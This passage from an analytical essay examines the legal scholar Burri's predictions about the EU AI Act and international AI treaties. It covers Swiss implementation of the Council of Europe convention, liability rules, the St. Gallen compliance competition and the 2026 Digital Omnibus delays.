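This is close to the conventional picture, in which states negotiate a treaty and then change their laws to comply with it. The Swiss foreign ministry (EDA) had also judged the timing differently from Burri. In 2022, it described international rules on AI as emerging on five levels at once: international law, soft law, national laws with effects abroad, technical standards and companies' own commitments, and the facts that technology creates. It thought the discussions were still early enough for Switzerland to influence them, and recommended joining the treaty negotiations.

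But Switzerland has not finished implementing the treaty. The Federal Office of Justice invited interested groups to a working day in October 2025, for which it prepared *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025). A year later, the government was still preparing binding measures, which it wants to supplement with guidelines and voluntary commitments, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). The treaty also leaves so much to its parties that Switzerland may not have to change much. If the plans go ahead, they will show that a treaty can guide a legislature that has not yet acted. That fits the lock-in argument but counts against the broader claim that international law plays no active role.

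The Swiss government is more cautious about a further treaty. In November 2026 it opposed a parliamentary motion on the AI summit that Geneva will host in June 2027. The sponsors wanted Switzerland to use the summit to start work on a binding agreement on severe risks from highly capable AI, an aim the government partly shared (Inside IT, *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab*, 2026).

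### Is EU law domestic, and have others copied it?

Burri's account depends on treating EU law as domestic. But the EU exists because states concluded treaties, and ministers from 27 governments negotiated the Act together with Parliament. One could therefore describe the Act as a successful international agreement. Burri's main example of international law being sidelined would then roughly fit the conventional picture, in which states agree on rules internationally and then apply them at home.

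Burri has good reasons for his choice, though. A regulation applies directly, and the Council can usually adopt one even if some governments vote against it, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join. The EU also behaved much like a state with its own legislation in the negotiations on the Framework Convention. Still, the objection narrows his claim, because he shows only that states outside the EU had no part in adopting the first comprehensive AI law, while EU governments were heavily involved.

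A second difficulty is that few countries have followed the Act. Many people expected a "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the way EU rules spread through market power. Companies that want to sell in the EU adopt its standards everywhere, then often lobby their own governments to adopt them too. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (March 2025), Almada expected the effect to be limited for AI. He saw signs of EU influence in a Colorado law and a Brazilian bill. But South Korea's law and Japan's bill avoided the stricter requirements, China largely followed its own path, and the Trump administration was pushing back against EU regulation. He also thought many countries may lack the expertise to run a system like the EU's.

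Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, also regards the Act as one approach among several. He expects regulators, including the EU, to learn from each other's results and copy selectively.

This weakens Burri's argument in one respect, because if national laws differ widely, there is no worldwide consensus for a treaty to restate. But different laws can still obstruct a treaty, since each government has its own rules to defend. Lock-in also doesn't require many countries to legislate. EU members make up 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 states, so one draft law was enough to constrain the Framework Convention. The EU would have much less weight in worldwide negotiations, so the Act would be less of an obstacle there.

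### What AI means for international law itself

Burri ends by asking international lawyers to examine how AI affects the basic concepts of international law. Outside the weapons debate, they had neglected this question and mostly asked how international law should regulate AI. He names jurisdiction, due diligence, control and precaution as concepts to reassess, but does not work out how they should change. States could start reassessing them without a new treaty, because these concepts are already part of international law.

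Jurisdiction, a state's authority to make and enforce rules, has traditionally depended largely on territory. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output there. A Canadian company whose program ranks applicants for a job in Spain could fall under the laws of both places. Due diligence requires a state to take reasonable care to prevent private actors under its authority from seriously harming other states, but it is unclear how closely a state must supervise an AI developer to meet that standard.

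Control matters because a state can be responsible for the acts of people it directs. This is harder to judge when an official gives an AI system only a general goal and the system chooses the steps. Precaution means acting against a serious danger before it is fully proven. In 2020, the European Parliament asked for this principle to be at the heart of any AI regulation, but the Act's recitals do not mention it.

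## What Burri expected the Act to do, and what followed

Burri also had expectations about how heavily the law would burden companies, how far its duties would reach and who could enforce them. In the primer, Burri and von Bothmer called the proposal "clever, well written and balanced". They thought it carefully tried to spare companies undue paperwork and that the Commission had learned some lessons from the GDPR. They also thought it marked the arrival of the regulatory state in AI and "the end of unbridled freedom in all things AI".

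They expected the Council and Parliament to change the text substantially, which was a safe prediction for a first draft, and this happened twice. The proposal had 85 articles and the Act has 113. In 2026, Parliament and the Council amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus before the high-risk rules had started to apply.

### Do high-risk duties spill over into other AI?

Burri expected the Act's strict duties to affect far more AI than the high-risk category covers. AI is versatile, so a minor change in its intended use can move a system from low to high risk. His example is a low-risk image recognition algorithm that someone later uses for facial recognition. Developers would have to anticipate such changes and plan for the high-risk duties early.

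Suppose a company sells software that recognises products on supermarket shelves, and a security firm retrains it to recognise people in a shopping centre. The altered system is high-risk if it identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. Software that only checks whether the person holding a phone owns it is not high-risk on this ground, so Burri's example holds for only some kinds of facial recognition.

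Under Article 28 of the proposal, anyone who changed the intended purpose of a high-risk system became its provider in place of the original one. Read literally, this did not cover the shelf software, because it was not high-risk before the change. The security firm might still have counted as a provider under the general definition. Article 25 of the Act covers such cases because it applies to anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists two other ways for a deployer to take on a provider's duties: selling the system under its own brand and modifying it substantially.

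Article 25 makes spill-over weaker for the original developer than Burri expected. The software company is no longer the provider of the altered system. It must give the security firm the necessary information and technical access, but it can avoid even this by stating clearly that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. The Act also defines "intended purpose" by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The company can therefore avoid most of the duties with a sentence in the manual.

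But a company that wants customers in high-risk fields cannot use that sentence. The security firm will have trouble reconstructing how someone else collected the training data, so it has good reason to choose a supplier that kept records. The Act makes some spill-over compulsory for general-purpose models, because their providers must generally supply documentation to companies that build on the model, even if nobody has yet used it for a high-risk purpose.

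### Who can sue a provider?

Burri asked whether individuals or competitors could sue a provider that breached its procedural duties, for instance by failing to keep logs. He also asked how courts would treat a provider's own judgment of risk. The proposal left enforcement to public authorities and did not settle either question.

In September 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such lawsuits easier. Courts could have ordered providers of high-risk AI to disclose evidence. Under certain conditions, they would also have presumed that a provider's breach of duty had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

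The EU did revise its general rules on defective products, adopting a new Product Liability Directive in October 2024 that treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If injured people show that a product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts the presumption.

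This largely answers Burri's question about an enormously beneficial system that causes harm through a risk its maker had accepted. If a surgical robot injures a patient, the manufacturer cannot defend itself just by showing that it followed every step of Article 9 and judged the risk acceptable, because the court assesses the robot's safety independently.

The directive helps the job applicant whom a hiring program wrongly ranked low much less. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a lost job opportunity. The withdrawn directive would have helped her more because it also covered discrimination claims. She can still sue the employer under existing discrimination law or complain to the authority that supervises the Act.

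Consumer organisations can now also sue, because the Act is on the list of EU laws that they can enforce through collective lawsuits. Competitors depend on national rules against unfair competition, which differ between countries. No court can rule on a breach of the high-risk duties until those duties apply.

### The St. Gallen Grand Challenge

Burri also set up a practical test of whether people could apply the law. He had attended a 2015 robotics competition in Los Angeles run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, and wanted something similar for law, he explained in an interview with Zakrevskaya (2023) in *University of St.Gallen Grand Challenge*. Teams would assess real AI products under the coming Act, and their assessments might also reveal deficiencies in the Act.

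He had expected six teams, but more than 30 applied. Vörös and Boucher (2023) report in *EU AI Law Under Stress Test* that the organisers chose twelve from ten countries. Both work at the Swiss defence ministry's drone and robotics centre, which was a partner in the event and recruited three robotics start-ups for it. The final took place on 18 and 19 July 2023. The teams used the version of the Act that the European Parliament had just approved, not the 2021 proposal or the final text.

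Each team assessed four applications. A company presented its product for half an hour and then answered each team's questions for about fifteen minutes. The teams had until the next morning to write reports of up to 13 pages. The products included a delivery robot, autonomous construction machines, a security robot and a Deutsche Telekom system that blocks fraudulent calls. A jury, mostly of lawyers, selected two finalists, who then assessed a Mercedes-Benz application based on ChatGPT. The jury declared a tie and split the prize of 100,000 Swiss francs. According to the University of St.Gallen's *International experts test the new EU law on artificial intelligence* (2023), one juror was a Mercedes-Benz board member; this was an awkward choice, although the jury was judging the teams and not the car maker.

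One of the losing teams, Scantamburlo, Falcarin and colleagues, published its method in *Software Systems Compliance with the AI Act* (2024). The team began with a one-page card for each product, listing its purpose, benefits, foreseeable misuse and possible harm. The card for a delivery robot listed transporting illegal goods as a misuse and injuring people with reduced mobility as a harm. The team classed the robot as high-risk because it fell under the EU's machinery law. They then used a checklist to score the provider's progress on each group of duties from 1 ("not initiated") to 5 ("completed"), and recommended next steps in order of urgency.

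Classifying the products proved hard. *ER 18*, a post in the Ethical Reckoner newsletter by Emmie Hine of the winning team, LegalAIzers, describes a long night of reading other laws to decide whether a robot was machinery or a test was a medical device. Hine concluded that most high-risk AI would probably fall into that category through product law rather than the much-discussed list in Annex III. Her team first thought that an application designed to "nudge" its users might be banned, then classified it as low-risk. The provider of such an application would face either a ban or hardly any duties, depending on how someone reads a few vague words.

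Dinneen, Batura and colleagues (2023) found in *Regulating AI to ensure Fundamental Human Rights* that some companies had given little thought to risk. They asked one company about risk management for a robot that would move through public spaces. Its representative replied that the robot could detect and avoid people, so there were no further risks to consider. The company had not thought about pets, or about the robot losing power in front of an ambulance. Another provider argued that its system, which contained a language model, could not be biased against users because it could not cause immediate physical harm. These are anecdotes, but they bear directly on Burri's objection to Article 9, because a provider cannot judge a risk it has not thought of.

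The wording of the duties was also a problem. The draft required logs that made the system traceable to an "appropriate" degree, and Dinneen and colleagues doubted that developers could tell from this what to log, in how much detail or for how long. They also warned that monitoring and record-keeping can be very difficult to add to a finished system. The co-founder of Swiss-Mile, the start-up behind one of the robots, told Vörös and Boucher that his company could now plan for logging while the robot was still in development. This somewhat supports the spill-over argument, because a developer that might later enter a high-risk market has the same reason to build in logs early.

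Despite these problems, both teams thought companies could comply. Scantamburlo and colleagues found that experience with the GDPR helped a lot, since both laws require risk assessments, data governance, documentation and staff training. They expected compliance to work if companies added it to existing procedures and left it to experts, though they admitted that smaller firms may not be able to afford such experts. Hine thought most of the companies still had much work to do.

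However, the competition is fairly weak evidence that the law works. The companies had volunteered, and the teams saw few documents or test results. Dinneen and colleagues compare the task to judging a car's safety by listening to its engineers. The jury had only a few hours to read more than forty reports, and nobody had an official answer to check them against. It would be more informative to check whether the teams put the same product in the same category. Neither of the two longer accounts makes this comparison, and confidentiality agreements limited what the teams could publish.

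Burri (2023) presented the competition as a new type of challenge in *A challenge for the law and artificial intelligence*, a short comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. During the competition, he had said that some articles of the Act would probably be "difficult to apply in practice or leave too much discretion open".

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I for which most of the Act's duties do not apply directly. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the reason was that applying the machinery regulation and the Act together might create overlaps. A team assessing the delivery robot would now have to start with the machinery regulation.

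### Burri's advice to Switzerland in 2024

On 3 December 2024, Burri spoke at a meeting in Bern on how Switzerland might regulate AI. The slides by Cudré-Mauroux, Braun Binder and Burri (2024), in *KI regulieren*, give his eight recommendations only as brief headings. He advised lawmakers to spell out oversight duties for each application of AI. He also warned that human intervention is not a cure-all for "hot" AI, which the slides contrast with "cold" AI but do not define.

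In *Human Control Redressed* (2023), Burri worked with Serhiy Kandul and others on an experiment in which participants guessed whether a spacecraft in a computer game would land safely. They were worse at predicting landings by an AI than landings by people. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them and stop them where appropriate, but a supervisor who cannot tell when a system is about to fail may not know when to stop it. One game is a narrow basis for conclusions about hospitals or police forces, but the result supports Burri's call for oversight rules that fit the application.

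Burri also told the meeting not to assume that modern AI can be explained. Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist who spoke at the same event, said that the way developers train these models makes them inherently unreliable, and that research can reduce the unreliability but not remove it. If Burri is correct about explanations, the right to explicable AI that he had found missing from the proposal would keep some modern systems out of high-risk uses.

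Burri also said that comprehensive AI regulation strongly affects innovation and that existing law already covers much of AI. He argued that lawmakers should deal with AI's social effects separately from the risks of operating it. He thought the most promising approach was to combine general principles with adjustments to specialised laws, and he recommended that Switzerland not adopt the EU's regulation for now.

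The slides do not show that Burri had retreated from his 2021 praise of the draft as "clever, well written and balanced". In 2024 he was advising a country outside the EU on whether to copy the law, which was by then longer and considerably changed. He had also noted in the chapter that a single law for all AI is necessarily less specific than separate laws for each sector.

The slides do not give his reasons for the advice. Nadja Braun Binder, a law professor at the University of Basel, gave several of her own at the same meeting. She said that the Act is meant to harmonise the EU's internal market, which is not Switzerland's concern, and that its rules are very vague. It was also far from certain that the EU would recognise Swiss conformity assessments. She expected the EU's technical standards to matter in Switzerland in any case. In 2025, the Swiss government also decided against copying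 the Act. A country that had copied the Act in 2024 would have had to decide less than two years later whether to copy the amendments too.

### Costs, standards and postponed deadlines

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package to simplify digital legislation. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026, as European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This was six days before the high-risk rules for systems listed in Annex III would have started to apply. The European Parliament's research service gives the current timetable:

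| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the Omnibus; a transparency duty for certain AI systems that generate content and were already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for systems listed in Annex III, 16 months later than planned |
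| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, 12 months later than planned |

The "end of unbridled freedom" is therefore coming at different times for different companies. Makers of large language models have had duties since 2025, while companies that sell hiring software will not have high-risk duties until more than six years after the Act was proposed.

It is harder to say whether the Act avoids an undue burden. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, says the Commission estimated a cost of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, reports a cost of about €29,300 a year per system and notes that the burden remains despite the delay. That figure nearly matches the €29,277 in a study the Commission ordered for its 2021 proposal, so it is probably an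 old forecast rather than a record of what companies have spent. Such a sum might matter to a start-up with a single product but would hardly affect a large bank.

The EU presented the Omnibus as "simplification" and "burden reduction", which suggests that its legislators no longer thought the balance was quite right. The amendments ease some requirements for smaller companies. Raposo writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". But the delay was partly due to missing technical standards, which is a different problem from overly heavy duties, since a company can find a duty reasonable and still not know how to fulfil it. The teams in St. Gallen had run into this problem three years earlier, when Dinneen and colleagues called for AI-specific standards to prevent conflicting interpretations.

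According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission refers companies to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. The way the standards bodies work has also drawn criticism, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027, providers will have to work out for themselves what the articles require, much as the teams in St. Gallen did.
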